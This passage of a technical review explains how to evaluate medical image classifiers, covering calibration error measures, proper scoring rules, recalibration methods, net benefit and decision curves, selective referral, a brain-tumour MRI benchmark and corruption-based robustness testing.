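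Maximum calibration error (MCE) is the largest gap in any bin, 0.10 in this example. It suits uses where the worst error matters most, but a nearly empty bin can determine it. One more wrong prediction, with a confidence of 0.55 and alone in its bin, would raise the MCE from 0.10 to 0.55 but the ECE only from 0.085 to 0.090.

The ECE also depends on where the bins begin and end. The next table merges bins without changing any prediction.

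| Bins | ECE | MCE |
|---|---|---|
| All three separate | 0.085 | 0.100 |
| 0.80 and 0.95 merged | 0.085 | 0.094 |
| 0.60 and 0.80 merged | 0.065 | 0.090 |
| All merged | 0.065 | 0.065 |

Merging the 0.80 and 0.95 groups doesn't change the ECE because the classifier is overconfident in both, but merging the 0.60 and 0.80 groups lowers it because underconfidence at 0.60 offsets overconfidence at 0.80. Shifting the bins can have the same effect. With bins 0.3 wide and edges at 0.40, 0.70 and 1.00, the ECE is 0.085. Moving the edges to 0.55 and 0.85 puts the 0.60 and 0.80 groups in the same bin and lowers the ECE to 0.065.

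Adaptive ECE chooses the bin edges so that every bin holds the same number of cases. *Understanding Calibration of Deep Neural Networks for Medical Image Classification* (Sambyal, Niyaz and colleagues, 2023) explains that neural networks tend to be overconfident, so most predictions fall into the top few equal-width bins, and those bins determine the result. Adaptive ECE still depends on the number of bins, which the tester has to choose. With two bins of 50 cases, the example gives 0.065 again.

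### How ECE misleads

Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out within a single bin. Suppose the 50 cases at 0.95 were instead 25 at 0.92, all correct, and 25 at 0.98, of which 18 were correct. A bin from 0.9 to 1.0 would still have 43 correct predictions and an average confidence of 0.95, so the ECE would stay at 0.085. Splitting the bin at 0.95 would raise the ECE to 0.125 and show that the most confident predictions are wrong 28% of the time.

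Narrower bins show more detail but contain fewer cases, and with few cases, chance alone produces gaps between confidence and accuracy. Because ECE uses the absolute values of these gaps, they can't cancel out, and even a perfectly calibrated classifier scores above zero. Reinke and colleagues show this with a simulation. For the 100 cases, a perfectly calibrated classifier would have an average ECE of about 0.047 and would score 0.085 or worse in about 7% of such test sets. With 10,000 cases in the same proportions, the average would fall to about 0.005.

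Bootstrap intervals for ECE have the same problem, because resampling adds more noise. After Van Calster and colleagues recalibrated ADNEX on the test data, its ECE was 0.017, which is below the entire 95% bootstrap interval of 0.019 to 0.050. A tester therefore needs to compare an ECE close to zero with what chance would produce. They can simulate this by keeping the stated probabilities, drawing new outcomes from them many times and recalculating the ECE each time.

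Top-label ECE also ignores the probabilities of all diagnoses except the predicted one. A dermatology classifier could predict "benign mole" with the right confidence but always split the remaining probability wrongly between melanoma and harmless alternatives, and its ECE would be unaffected. Class-wise calibration error, also called static calibration error, accounts for this by calculating the ECE of each diagnosis's probability and averaging the results. *CARD* (2026), a study of MRI segmentation, reports it alongside ordinary ECE. Some papers, including one by Sambyal and colleagues, define adaptive calibration error as an average over diagnoses too, so figures under that name are not always comparable.

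The same weakness can hide a consistent error even with only two classes. Suppose half the patients have a stated risk of 10% but a real risk of 20%, and the other half have a stated risk of 90% but are all ill. Every stated risk is ten points too low. At a threshold of 50%, the classifier has 90% confidence in each prediction. It is right for 80% of the low-risk patients and all of the high-risk patients, or 90% overall, so top-label ECE is zero. ECE calculated from the risk of disease, the method Van Calster and colleagues use, is 0.10. A paper on a two-class task needs to state which version it used.

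A low ECE does not mean that a classifier is useful. Ferrer and Ramos (2024) point out in *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* that a system is perfectly calibrated if it always returns the overall frequency of each class. If 0.5% of screened women have cancer, giving every woman a risk of 0.5% results in an ECE of zero but doesn't help identify who should have a biopsy.

### Scoring rules and calibration loss

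The Brier score and log loss avoid bins by comparing each probability with what turned out to be true for that patient. For a disease that is present (outcome 1) or absent (outcome 0),

Brier score = average of (stated risk − outcome)².

The multiclass version, summed over the diagnoses, has a worst value of 2 instead of 1. Log loss is

log loss = average of −ln(probability given to the true diagnosis).

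Log loss penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily. Giving the true diagnosis a probability of 1% adds 4.6 to the sum over patients, and giving it 0% makes the log loss infinite.

Both are strictly proper scoring rules, meaning that only the true probabilities give the best score on average. If a patient's real risk is 30%, the expected Brier score is 0.21 for a stated 30%, 0.25 for a stated 50% and 0.30 for a stated 0%. Accuracy at a threshold of 50% is the same for a stated 0% and a stated 30%. In the ten-patient example, where squeezing the scores left AUROC and accuracy unchanged, the Brier score worsens from 0.095 to 0.202. Giving everyone the base rate of 40% would score 0.24. A strictly proper scoring rule penalizes wrong probabilities without rewarding the base-rate classifier, and its average over the test cases has no binning bias.

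A scoring rule combines calibration with discrimination, so classifiers that differ in both can get the same score. Suppose two classifiers predict a disease that half the patients have. The first gives each patient a risk of 30% or 70%, and these risks match the observed rates of disease. The second gives only 0% or 100%, and is wrong for 21% of the patients in each group. Both have a Brier score of 0.21. The second separates patients better, and replacing its 0% and 100% with 21% and 79% would reduce its score to 0.166. The first is already calibrated, so recalibration would not improve its score.

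Calibration loss, the measure that Ferrer and Ramos recommend for diagnosing miscalibration, is this possible gain:

calibration loss = score before recalibration − score after recalibration.

The calibration loss, the part of the Brier score that recalibration removes, is 0.044 for the second classifier and zero for the first. The score that remains reflects discrimination. For the 100 cases in the ECE example, the Brier score is 0.1763 when the outcome is whether the prediction is right. Replacing each group's confidence with its observed accuracy reduces the score to 0.1687, so the calibration loss is 0.0076, or about 4% of the original score. Most of the rest comes from uncertainty about which predictions are right.

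Calibration loss depends on the correction method. Fitting the correction to the test cases also exaggerates the gain from correction, so in the 100-case example even a perfectly calibrated classifier would appear to have a loss of about 0.0045. Fitting the correction on separate data avoids this bias.

### What medical statisticians recommend

In *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (*Lancet Digital Health*, December 2025), Van Calster and colleagues assessed 32 measures for models that predict whether a disease is present. They checked whether each measure is proper and whether it has a clear focus, meaning that it is either purely statistical or correctly accounts for the consequences of wrong decisions. Seventeen measures met both criteria and fourteen met one. The F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of positive predictions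 that are correct, met neither. The table gives the detailed advice from the paper's 2024 preprint.

| Domain | Measures assessed | Recommended | Advised against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 3 | AUROC | Area under the precision-recall curve; partial AUROC |
| Calibration | 6 | Calibration plot | None |
| Overall performance | 9 | Plot of the stated risks for patients with and without the disease | Discrimination slope; mean absolute prediction error |
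| Classification | 11 | None | Accuracy, balanced accuracy, F1 and four others |
| Clinical utility | 3 | Net benefit or expected cost, each with its curve | None |

Sensitivity and specificity are also improper measures, but the preprint accepts them as descriptive if authors report both. It treats ECE and the calibration intercept and slope as optional. The objection to ECE is that it hides the nature and direction of the error. For ADNEX, the calibration plot clearly shows that nearly all the estimated risks were too low, which can't be seen from the ECE of 0.091.

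Accuracy can mislead for reasons other than the rarity of a disease. At the 10% threshold that doctors often use for ADNEX, recalibration reduced accuracy from 79% to 69% and balanced accuracy from 80% to 70%, even though it improved the risk estimates. More women had an estimated risk above 10%, so the model flagged more benign tumours. A 10% threshold implies that up to nine unnecessary operations are acceptable for each cancer treated, but accuracy gives false alarms and missed cancers equal weight. Net benefit, which weights false alarms by the harm that the threshold implies, hardly changed (0.443 before and 0.444 after).

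Kocak and colleagues and Cabitza and colleagues both criticize AUROC as misleading for rare diseases. Van Calster and colleagues reject this criticism too. They argue that AUROC correctly measures discrimination, and that the precision-recall curve leaves out healthy patients whom the model correctly identifies. Both sides agree that AUROC cannot show whether a model is useful, so reporting net benefit alongside it addresses much of the concern.

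The preprint labels ECE strictly proper, which by its own definition means that only the correct probabilities give the best score. This is doubtful, because a classifier that always predicts the base rate also has an ECE of zero when the sample is large enough. The recommendation is unaffected, since the preprint already favors the plot over ECE.

### Why machine learning still uses ECE

Recent machine learning papers still rely on ECE. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, describes it as the measure publications usually report and as more stable than an unweighted sum of the gaps. *MedCORE* (2026), a study of medical image diagnosis, combines it with reliability diagrams, and Li and Oluwadare reported it with the Brier score. *MVC-Bench* (2026) uses ECE, MCE and adaptive error to compare medical models that process both images and text.

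There are practical reasons for this. *MVC-Bench* covers 12 model configurations and several datasets, and it is far easier to fit that many numbers in a table than that many plots on a page. ECE can also be read as a gap in percentage points, whereas a Brier score has no such simple meaning. Some classifiers return a probability only for the most likely class, and Lane notes that testers can then assess only top-label calibration.

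But papers can use the same metric name for different calculations. *MVC-Bench* reports values for maximum calibration error that are smaller than its ECE values. This is impossible under the usual definitions, because the largest gap cannot be smaller than a weighted average of the gaps, so the benchmark presumably uses a different formula. Authors who report ECE should at least give the number and type of bins, whether they used confidence or the risk of disease, and the size of the test set.

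Ferrer and Ramos go further than the medical statisticians and argue that calibration measures should play no part in judging a finished system. If one classifier has a lower ECE and another a lower error rate, the two numbers don't show which to choose, but a proper scoring rule does. They would use calibration measures only during development, to decide whether to add a correction. If nobody can change the system, they see no practical reason to report its calibration.

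This is a good argument for ranking classifiers, and Van Calster and colleagues also consider overall scores more useful for that purpose. It is less convincing for a hospital judging a single classifier. ADNEX's Brier score of 0.133 doesn't show that a stated risk of 10% corresponds to an actual risk of about 20%, which a doctor who applies a 10% threshold needs to know. Even if the hospital can't change the model, it can tell doctors that the stated risks are too low or decide not to use the tool.

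### Choosing measures for a task

| Task | Plot | Numbers to report with it |
|---|---|---|
| Binary: one disease, present or absent | Smoothed calibration plot of the risk of disease | Intercept, slope, Brier score |
| Multiclass: one diagnosis from several | Reliability diagram of confidence, and one plot for each diagnosis that changes treatment | Class-wise error, multiclass Brier score or log loss, calibration loss |
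| Multilabel: several findings possible in one image | One calibration plot for each finding | Intercept, slope and Brier score for each finding |

For a binary task, the calibration plot should include a 95% confidence band and show how many patients received each level of risk. Van Calster and colleagues cite early recommendations of at least 100 to 200 patients in the smaller outcome group. With fewer, it is more realistic to estimate the intercept and slope than a detailed curve, because they are only two numbers. ECE is optional here, and the tester should calculate it from the predicted risk of disease.

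For a multiclass task, top-label ECE measures only how far to trust the predicted diagnosis. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* (2025) describes top-label calibration as the weakest of the calibration definitions, and notes that checking class-wise calibration takes more work as the number of classes grows. The tester can reduce that work by checking only the probabilities that affect the clinical decision. For example, if a dermatologist will cut out any malignant lesion, the tester can add up the probabilities of all the malignant diagnoses and check the total as a binary risk. This check is necessary even if each diagnosis is calibrated separately, because with four or more diagnoses the total can still be miscalibrated.

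Measures of canonical calibration are hard to use. Reinke and colleagues warn that an estimator based on smoothing becomes problematic above ten classes and unreliable in small samples, and that the kernel calibration error can return negative values. They also list the square root of the Brier score as an upper bound on canonical error, but this bound can be very loose. For Li and Oluwadare's ResNet50, tested on data split by patient, the bound is 0.30, compared with a top-label ECE of 0.032.

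In a multilabel task, such as reading chest X-rays that may show both fluid and an enlarged heart, the probabilities need not add up to 100%, and no single top label represents the whole prediction. When a finding is rare, the images without it dominate the average calibration error. Suppose 10 of 1,000 X-rays show a collapsed lung. The classifier gives 980 of the X-rays a risk of 0.5%, and five of these show a collapse. It gives the other 20 a risk of 60%, and five of these also show a collapse. The ECE is only 0.007, even though the stated risk in the flagged group is 60% and the real one is 25%.

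*An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (2026), a study of models that classify clinical conditions, similarly found that calibration error was substantially larger for the positive class than for the negative class, whatever the number of bins. A tester can check for this imbalance by reporting the error separately for images above the decision threshold. The tester should group images by their stated probability, not by their true label, because among images that show a collapsed lung the observed frequency is always 100%, even if the classifier is perfectly calibrated.

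## Correcting the probabilities and testing them in decisions

Recalibration can often correct a classifier's probabilities without retraining the network. The correction changes a patient's care only if it moves the predicted risk across a decision threshold, so an evaluation has to test the decisions as well as the probabilities.

### Temperature scaling

A neural network gives each diagnosis a raw score, or logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 100%. Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number T, the temperature, before this conversion. If z_k is the logit of diagnosis k,

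probability of k = exp(z_k / T) / sum over all diagnoses j of exp(z_j / T).

Suppose a skin classifier gives a photograph the logits 2, 1 and 0.

| Temperature | Melanoma (2) | Benign mole (1) | Other (0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| 1 (no change) | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% |

A temperature above 1 lowers the confidence, and one below 1 raises it. The diagnoses stay in the same order, so accuracy doesn't change. Developers choose the temperature that gives the lowest log loss on the recalibration set, which takes a fraction of a second.

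Many networks need a temperature above 1. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) suggest in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that this is because training can still reduce the log loss by raising confidence after a large network classifies nearly all its training images correctly. For one network that sorted photographs into 100 categories, temperature scaling reduced the ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%.

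Networks can also be underconfident. Albzour and Lam (2026), in *Reliability-Aware Ensemble Classification Under Class Imbalance*, trained networks on 962 images of cervical cells. Their best single network was 99.7% accurate but had an ECE of 0.073, which at that accuracy must come from underconfidence. Temperature scaling cut the ECE to 0.004 and the Brier score from 0.013 to 0.006. They fitted each temperature on only about 115 images.

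### Isotonic, vector and Dirichlet recalibration

A single temperature cannot help a classifier that overstates melanoma and understates benign moles. More flexible methods can, but they need more data.

Isotonic regression converts scores for one disease into risks using a step function that never decreases. It sorts the recalibration cases by score and merges neighbouring cases wherever the observed frequency of disease would otherwise fall. If five cases, from lowest score to highest, are healthy, ill, healthy, ill and ill, the fitted risks are 0%, 50%, 50%, 100% and 100%. The function can take almost any non-decreasing shape, but in this example a new patient with a low score would get a risk of 0% based on one healthy person. *Condition-Stratified Robustness Analysis of Post-Hoc Calibration Methods for Probabilistic Classifiers* (2026) warns of high variance when the recalibration set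 is small.

Vector scaling gives each diagnosis its own multiplier and offset. *Beyond temperature scaling* (Kull, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2019) introduced Dirichlet calibration, which also lets the original probability of each diagnosis affect the corrected probability of every other. The method takes the logarithms of the original probabilities, multiplies them by a square matrix of fitted numbers, adds an offset for each diagnosis and converts the results back into probabilities.

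| Method | Fitted numbers for 7 diagnoses | Data needed | Effect on order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 1 | Least; a few hundred images can be enough | Keeps the order of diagnoses within an image; with two classes, also keeps the order of cases |
| Vector scaling | 14 | Enough images of every diagnosis, including the rarest | Can change both |
| Dirichlet calibration | 56 | Much more, or a strong penalty on large corrections | Can change both |
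| Isotonic regression | Depends on the data | More than temperature scaling, especially at extreme scores | For one disease, never reverses two cases but can create ties |

With three or more diagnoses, even temperature scaling can change how cases rank by their probability of a given diagnosis. Suppose a classifier gives one photograph probabilities of 50% for melanoma, 48% for benign mole and 2% for other, and gives another 46%, 27% and 27%. At a temperature of 0.5, their melanoma probabilities become 52% and 59%, so the second photograph now ranks above the first. The AUROC for melanoma can therefore change slightly.

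The number of images needed for recalibration depends on the task. In *Auditing Routing Entropy as an Uncertainty Signal in Attention-Residual Transformers* (2026), cutting the recalibration set for a ten-category photograph task from 5,000 images to 250 raised the ECE after temperature scaling from 0.011 to 0.024. With two more flexible methods, it rose from about 0.011 to about 0.035. Rare diagnoses make the problem worse. Albzour and Lam's recalibration sets each held only about nine images of carcinoma, too few to estimate a trustworthy multiplier and offset. A developer can check whether a correction is stable by refitting it on random halves of the recalibration set and comparing the results.

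Guo and colleagues found that vector scaling did about as well as temperature scaling, while a full matrix of corrections raised the ECE of the 100-category network from 16.5% to 25.5%. Vector scaling did better in *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026), which compared dozens of methods in nearly 2,000 experiments, 41 of them on images, including breast ultrasound and skin lesions. It ranked third among the multiclass methods, behind two related methods that penalize large corrections, while Dirichlet calibration was barely better than temperature scaling. The results probably differ partly because Guo and colleagues used top-label ECE, while Berta and colleagues used the Brier score, which covers every diagnosis.

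Testers should report raw and recalibrated results side by side. The raw results describe the product that a hospital without recalibration data would use, and a correction fitted at one hospital may fail at another. The comparison should include a proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score, as well as ECE. Berta and colleagues found that staircase-like corrections did well on ECE but often made the Brier score worse, because they give the same probability to patients whose risks differ.

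### From harms to a decision threshold

The right threshold depends on the harms of the two possible mistakes. Let M be the harm of missing the disease in an ill patient and H the harm of a false alarm in a healthy one, each compared with the correct decision. For a patient with risk p, acting has an expected harm of (1 − p) × H and not acting has an expected harm of p × M. The two are equal at the threshold t, where

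t / (1 − t) = H / M, so t = H / (H + M).

If a missed cancer is nine times as harmful as an unnecessary operation, the threshold for operating is 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%. Clinicians can disagree widely about this ratio. For ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, Van Calster and colleagues report that discussions with clinicians from different countries gave thresholds from 5% to 40%. A doctor accepts up to 19 false alarms for each cancer treated at a threshold of 5%, and up to 1.5 at 40%.

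Many studies instead pick the threshold that maximizes sensitivity plus specificity. Van Calster and colleagues object that this gives the two equal importance, which is almost never right in medicine. The derivation also assumes that p is the patient's real risk. If the stated risks are half the real ones, a doctor who applies a 10% threshold is using a real risk of 20%, as if a missed cancer were only four times as harmful as a false alarm.

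### Net benefit

Net benefit counts the true positives and subtracts the false positives, weighted by the harm ratio:

net benefit = TP / n − (FP / n) × t / (1 − t),

where n is the number of patients. At a threshold of 10% the weight is 1/9. The table applies this to 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have the disease. In the second row, miscalibration has lowered every score without changing the order of the patients.

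| Strategy | True positives | False positives | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, original scores | 90 | 270 | 0.09 − 0.27/9 = 0.06 |
| Classifier, lowered scores | 60 | 90 | 0.06 − 0.09/9 = 0.05 |
| Treat everyone | 100 | 900 | 0.10 − 0.90/9 = 0 |
| Treat no one | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A net benefit of 0.06 is equivalent to finding 60 ill patients per 1,000 with no false alarms. Lowering the scores avoids 180 false alarms, which are worth 20 true positives, but misses 30 more ill patients, for a net loss of 10 true positives per 1,000. AUROC is unchanged, and accuracy rises from 72% to 87% because most of the patients who are no longer flagged are healthy. Recalibration would restore the net benefit to 0.06.

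The 95% interval for the difference of 0.01 runs from about −0.001 to 0.021, so 1,000 patients are not quite enough to confirm the loss.

*Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (Hoessly, 2026) shows that comparing a classifier's net benefit with the default strategies is equivalent to making two checks. The classifier is better than treating no one if the disease rate among flagged patients is above the threshold, and better than treating everyone if the rate among unflagged patients is below it. With the lowered scores, 60 of the 150 flagged patients are ill (40%), as are 40 of the 850 unflagged ones (4.7%), so the classifier passes both checks at a 10% threshold.

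Worse miscalibration can make a classifier harmful. At a threshold of 5%, treating everyone has a net benefit of 0.053, but a classifier whose scores are so low that it flags only 40 ill and 30 healthy patients has a net benefit of 0.038. The disease rate among the unflagged patients is 6.5%, which is above the threshold, so on average they should have been treated. A classifier that overestimates risks can flag so many healthy patients that treating no one would be better. This usually happens at thresholds above the prevalence.

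### Decision curves

Because doctors and patients weigh harms differently, a single threshold is rarely enough. A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold over the range clinicians consider reasonable, alongside the lines for treating everyone and treating no one. The treat-no-one line is always at zero. In the example, the treat-everyone line falls from 0.053 at a threshold of 5% to zero at 10%, which equals the prevalence, and to −0.125 at 20%.

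A classifier is potentially useful at the thresholds where its curve is above both lines. Van Calster and colleagues found that ADNEX's curve was above both at every threshold from 5% to 40%, even though its predicted risks were too low. The threshold should not be chosen by the height of the curve, because net benefit is usually highest at low thresholds, where false alarms carry little weight. Hoessly also recommends showing uncertainty, for example with bootstrap bands, and warns that net benefit becomes arbitrary if the threshold does not reflect real harms and benefits.

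### Referring uncertain cases to a human

A hospital can also let the classifier handle the cases it is confident about and refer the rest to a doctor. Coverage is the share of cases the classifier handles, and risk here is the error rate among them. To draw a risk-coverage curve, the tester sorts the cases from most to least confident and calculates the error rate for the top 10%, the top 20% and so on up to all cases. A smaller area under the curve means fewer errors among the confident predictions.

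Good calibration does not guarantee a good referral curve. Suppose two classifiers each get 80 of 100 cases right. Classifier A has a confidence of 80% in every case, so it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence cannot be used to choose which cases to refer. Referring 20 at random leaves an error rate of about 20% among the rest. Classifier B has a confidence of 60% in every correct prediction and 55% in every wrong one. Its ECE is 0.43, but referring the 20 least confident cases removes every error.

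Confidence scores used in practice can do a poor job of ranking correct predictions above errors. Harikumar and Rana (2025), in *TRUST*, tested several on ordinary photographs. With one version of SIRC, a score designed for selecting reliable predictions, accuracy was 91.3% on the most confident fifth of images, slightly below the 92.1% on all images. With LogitNorm, a training method that limits overconfidence, accuracy was 99.95% on the most confident fifth and 94.4% on all images.

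Recalibration seldom improves how confidence scores rank predictions. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) explains that a correction that keeps the scores in the same order also keeps the ranking errors, and that temperature scaling has a negligible effect on the ranking in practice. Improving the ranking requires new information, for example from averaging several networks. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) suggests checking for room to improve by training a second model to predict the classifier's errors. If the second model predicts them much better than the classifier's own confidence does, the ranking is poor.

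Confidence is also a poor basis for choosing which patients to refer when the decision threshold is far from 50%. With a 10% threshold, the decision is least clear for a patient with a stated risk of 10%, but the classifier's confidence in "healthy" is 90%. Referring patients whose risk is near the threshold makes more sense.

### A benchmark on brain tumour MRI

*Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models* (Asare, November 2026) combines these tests in a comparison of six networks on 7,216 public MRI images showing glioma, meningioma, pituitary tumour or no tumour. Two were convolutional networks, which analyse an image by combining information from small neighbourhoods, and two were transformers, which can directly relate distant parts of the image. The other two were foundation models, already trained on very large image collections. One of these, MedSigLIP-448, had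 been trained on medical images paired with text.

Asare fitted all temperatures on 1,093 validation images and used the 1,600 test images once. An audit found that 36% of the test images had a near-duplicate in the public training folder. The networks' test accuracy ranged from 94.5% to 95.6%, and no two differed significantly after correction for multiple tests. On the 773 test images with no known duplicate or shared patient, accuracy ranged from 90.3% to 91.7%.

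The table shows calibration on the full test set before and after temperature scaling.

| Network | Temperature | ECE | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetV2-M | 0.58 | 0.040 → 0.037 | 0.0848 → 0.0865 | 0.228 → 0.262 |
| ConvNeXt-V2-Tiny | 0.63 | 0.058 → 0.035 | 0.0888 → 0.0915 | 0.233 → 0.244 |
| Swin-V2-S | 0.62 | 0.053 → 0.040 | 0.0982 → 0.1020 | 0.253 → 0.277 |
| ViT-L/16 | 0.64 | 0.062 → 0.031 | 0.0860 → 0.0877 | 0.232 → 0.234 |
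| DINOv2-L | 0.59 | 0.054 → 0.043 | 0.0954 → 0.0996 | 0.245 → 0.276 |
| MedSigLIP-448 | 0.58 | 0.041 → 0.039 | 0.0865 → 0.0881 | 0.234 → 0.270 |

ECE improved for every network, but the Brier score and log loss got worse, so reporting only ECE would have made the correction look like a clear success. All the temperatures were below 1 because the networks were underconfident on the validation images. Asare had trained them with label smoothing, which sets the target for the correct diagnosis below 100%. But the networks were 98% to 99% accurate on the validation images, which came from the same folder as the training images, and only about 95% accurate on the test images. The temperatures therefore raised confidence too far on the test images, and the remaining mistakes added more to the Brier score and log loss.

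Networks with similar ECE can differ in how well their confidence scores separate errors from correct predictions. After scaling, EfficientNetV2-M and MedSigLIP-448 had nearly the same ECE and made 71 and 74 errors, respectively. Referring the 160 least confident images left 43 errors for EfficientNetV2-M and 21 for MedSigLIP-448. A weighted average of the networks was no more accurate overall than the best single network, but its confidence scores separated errors better at lower coverage. When a fifth of the images were referred, it had about 3 errors left, compared with 11 for MedSigLIP-448.

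For the decision analysis, Asare asked whether a scan with a suspected tumour should move up the reading list. Three quarters of the test images showed a tumour, so Asare reweighted them to a prevalence of 10% and adjusted the probabilities to match. This adjustment lowers a tumour probability of 50%, for example, to about 4%. At a threshold of 10%, the five networks with tabulated results had a net benefit of 0.096 to 0.099, out of a maximum of 0.100. They missed 0.7 to 4.4 tumours per 1,000 scans.

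These figures are probably too good, because 391 of the 400 test images without a tumour came from a single source collection that supplied few of the tumour images. A network could therefore do well partly by recognizing the source. Asare treats the decision curves as an upper bound and does not claim they show a benefit to patients.

The networks differed far more clearly in the external test. Asare used a dataset described as coming from a hospital in Bangladesh, but 72% of its 5,941 images were near-duplicates of images in the original collection. The table covers the remaining 1,675.

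| Network | Internal accuracy | External accuracy | External ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/16 | 95.3% | 95.0% | 0.031 |
| ConvNeXt-V2-Tiny | 95.0% | 93.1% | 0.047 |
| EfficientNetV2-M | 95.6% | 93.0% | 0.055 |
| DINOv2-L | 94.8% | 92.7% | 0.056 |
| Swin-V2-S | 94.5% | 86.0% | 0.100 |
| MedSigLIP-448 | 95.4% | 77.6% | 0.205 |

Twelve of the 15 differences between pairs of networks were significant. MedSigLIP-448 did worst here, although it had the highest validation accuracy and the best referral results of the single networks. This is weak evidence against medical foundation models in general, because there was only one training run per network and one external dataset of uncertain origin. It is still a strong reason not to choose a network on internal results.

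MedSigLIP-448's average AUROC barely fell, from 0.985 to 0.981. The model still separated the diagnoses well but labelled about 22% of the tumour images "no tumour". Temperature scaling could not have corrected those labels, because it never changes the predicted diagnosis. Vector scaling might have corrected them, since it can lower the score for "no tumour" relative to the others, but fitting it would require labelled images from the new hospital.

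## Testing against noise and poor image quality

Asare's external test changed the hospital, the scanner and the patients at the same time, so it cannot show which change caused MedSigLIP-448's errors. A corruption test changes only the image quality, so any loss of accuracy or calibration comes from the degradation. It needs no new patients or labels, but it covers only the faults that the tester thinks to simulate.

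### Matching the corruption to the scanner

Each type of imaging machine produces its own faults, so researchers should choose test corruptions based on the physics of the scan. A list of corruptions designed for ordinary photographs will miss some of these faults and include others that never occur in a clinic.

| Images | Source of the fault | Corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Low-dose X-ray and CT | The detector receives few photons | Poisson noise |
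| MRI | Electronic noise in the receiver | Rician noise |
| Ultrasound; optical coherence tomography (OCT), which scans the retina's layers with light | Scattered waves interfere with each other | Speckle |
| Tissue slides | Uneven staining, poor focus | Colour shifts, stain deposits, defocus blur |

Photon counts follow a Poisson distribution. If a detector element receives N photons on average, its count has a standard deviation of √N, so the noise relative to the signal is 1/√N. Cutting the dose to a quarter doubles the relative noise.

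An MRI scanner measures its signal in two channels and displays the combined strength. If the true brightness is A, and n₁ and n₂ are independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the displayed brightness is

M = √((A + n₁)² + n₂²).

The measured brightness M has a Rician distribution. It can't be negative, so noise makes dark areas brighter. With σ = 10, a region with a true brightness of 0 appears at about 12.5 on average, while a region at 100 appears at about 100.5. Adding Gaussian noise instead would leave both averages unchanged, so the test would not reproduce this loss of contrast.

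Speckle is a grainy pattern that arises when structures too small to see scatter the imaging waves. It is stronger in bright areas, so simulations usually multiply each pixel by 1 + n, where n is Gaussian noise, instead of adding n.

*MedMNIST-C* (Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig, 2024) applies corruptions chosen in this way to 12 public datasets. Chest X-rays get several kinds of noise, including Poisson noise, while breast ultrasound gets speckle and motion blur. Tissue slides get stain deposits, air bubbles and defocus. Skin images get the black corners and printed characters that dermatoscopes and cameras leave. None of the 12 datasets contains MRI. *MedFM-Robust* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) covers MRI with uneven brightness and ghosting (faint copies of the anatomy), and also simulates metal streaks in CT and acoustic shadows in ultrasound.

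These formulas describe noise in the raw signal, but most datasets contain finished images, and noise added after image processing can look different from real noise. In CT, noise enters the X-ray projections, and reconstruction turns it into streaks and grain that is correlated between neighbouring pixels. Adding independent noise to each pixel of a finished slice reproduces neither effect. Ultrasound machines compress brightness logarithmically, which makes speckle roughly equal in bright and dark areas, so multiplying the finished image by random noise exaggerates speckle in the bright areas.

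Resizing also changes how much noise reaches the classifier. If software shrinks an image eightfold in each direction by averaging, each new pixel combines 64 old ones, and independent noise falls to an eighth of its original level. Noise added after the shrinking keeps its full strength. The tester should therefore add noise as early as the data allow and then run the normal processing. If only finished images are available, adding noise to them is still a useful stress test, but the result can't support a claim about a particular radiation dose.

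### How much to degrade the image

A corrupted image should still contain the evidence for its label. If noise completely hides a small tumour, no reader could be expected to answer "malignant", and a classifier's error on that image is only weak evidence of poor robustness.

The most direct solution is to ask experts. For *MedQ-Deg*, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2026) showed three radiologists a continuous range of each degradation. The radiologists marked the point up to which the diagnostic features stayed intact and a later point at which a diagnosis was difficult but still possible, and these became the two severity levels. The radiologists then reviewed every degraded image with its question and discarded about 8.3% of the pairs, for example because the image had become unreadable.

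Cui and colleagues set the severity of each corruption automatically with the structural similarity index, which is 1 for two identical images. Images at their mildest level have a similarity to the original of 0.90 to 0.98, and those at the most severe level 0.50 to 0.59. This makes different corruptions comparable in appearance but not in diagnostic difficulty. A slight blur can erase a hairline fracture while barely affecting the similarity of the whole image, and a change in contrast can lower the similarity without hiding anything. A team with little expert time could use the index to propose severity levels and have a radiologist read a sample of images at each level.

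Random noise also needs a fixed seed, the number that determines which random values the software generates. The tester can derive a seed for each image from its identifier and the type of corruption, so that every classifier receives exactly the same noisy pixels. Setting one seed for the whole run is less safe, because processing the images in a different order would change the noise that each one gets. Resetting the same seed for every image would give them all the same noise pattern. Repeating the test with a few more seeds per image shows how much the result depends on chance.

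In practice, only some of a hospital's images are poor. In *Towards the Generation of Medical Imaging Classifiers Robust to Common Perturbations* (2024), Chuah, Yan and colleagues therefore degraded a random share of the test images, from 20% to 100%, and averaged the error over 200 such test sets. A classifier's error on clean images and its error on degraded ones are enough to predict this average. If they are 10% and 30%, the expected error with 20% of the images degraded is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 30%, or 14%.

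### Corruption error

Some corruptions are harder than others for every classifier. Di Salvo and colleagues adjust for this by dividing a classifier's errors by those of a reference network. They use the balanced error, which is 1 minus balanced accuracy, at five severities. For one corruption,

BE = sum of the classifier's errors / sum of the reference's errors.

The relative balanced error (rBE) first subtracts each network's error on clean images, so it compares only the losses:

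rBE = sum of (classifier's error − its clean error) / sum of (reference's error − its clean error).

The final scores are averages over all corruptions. The table gives an invented example for one corruption.

| | Clean | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Sum of 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.45 | 1.60 |
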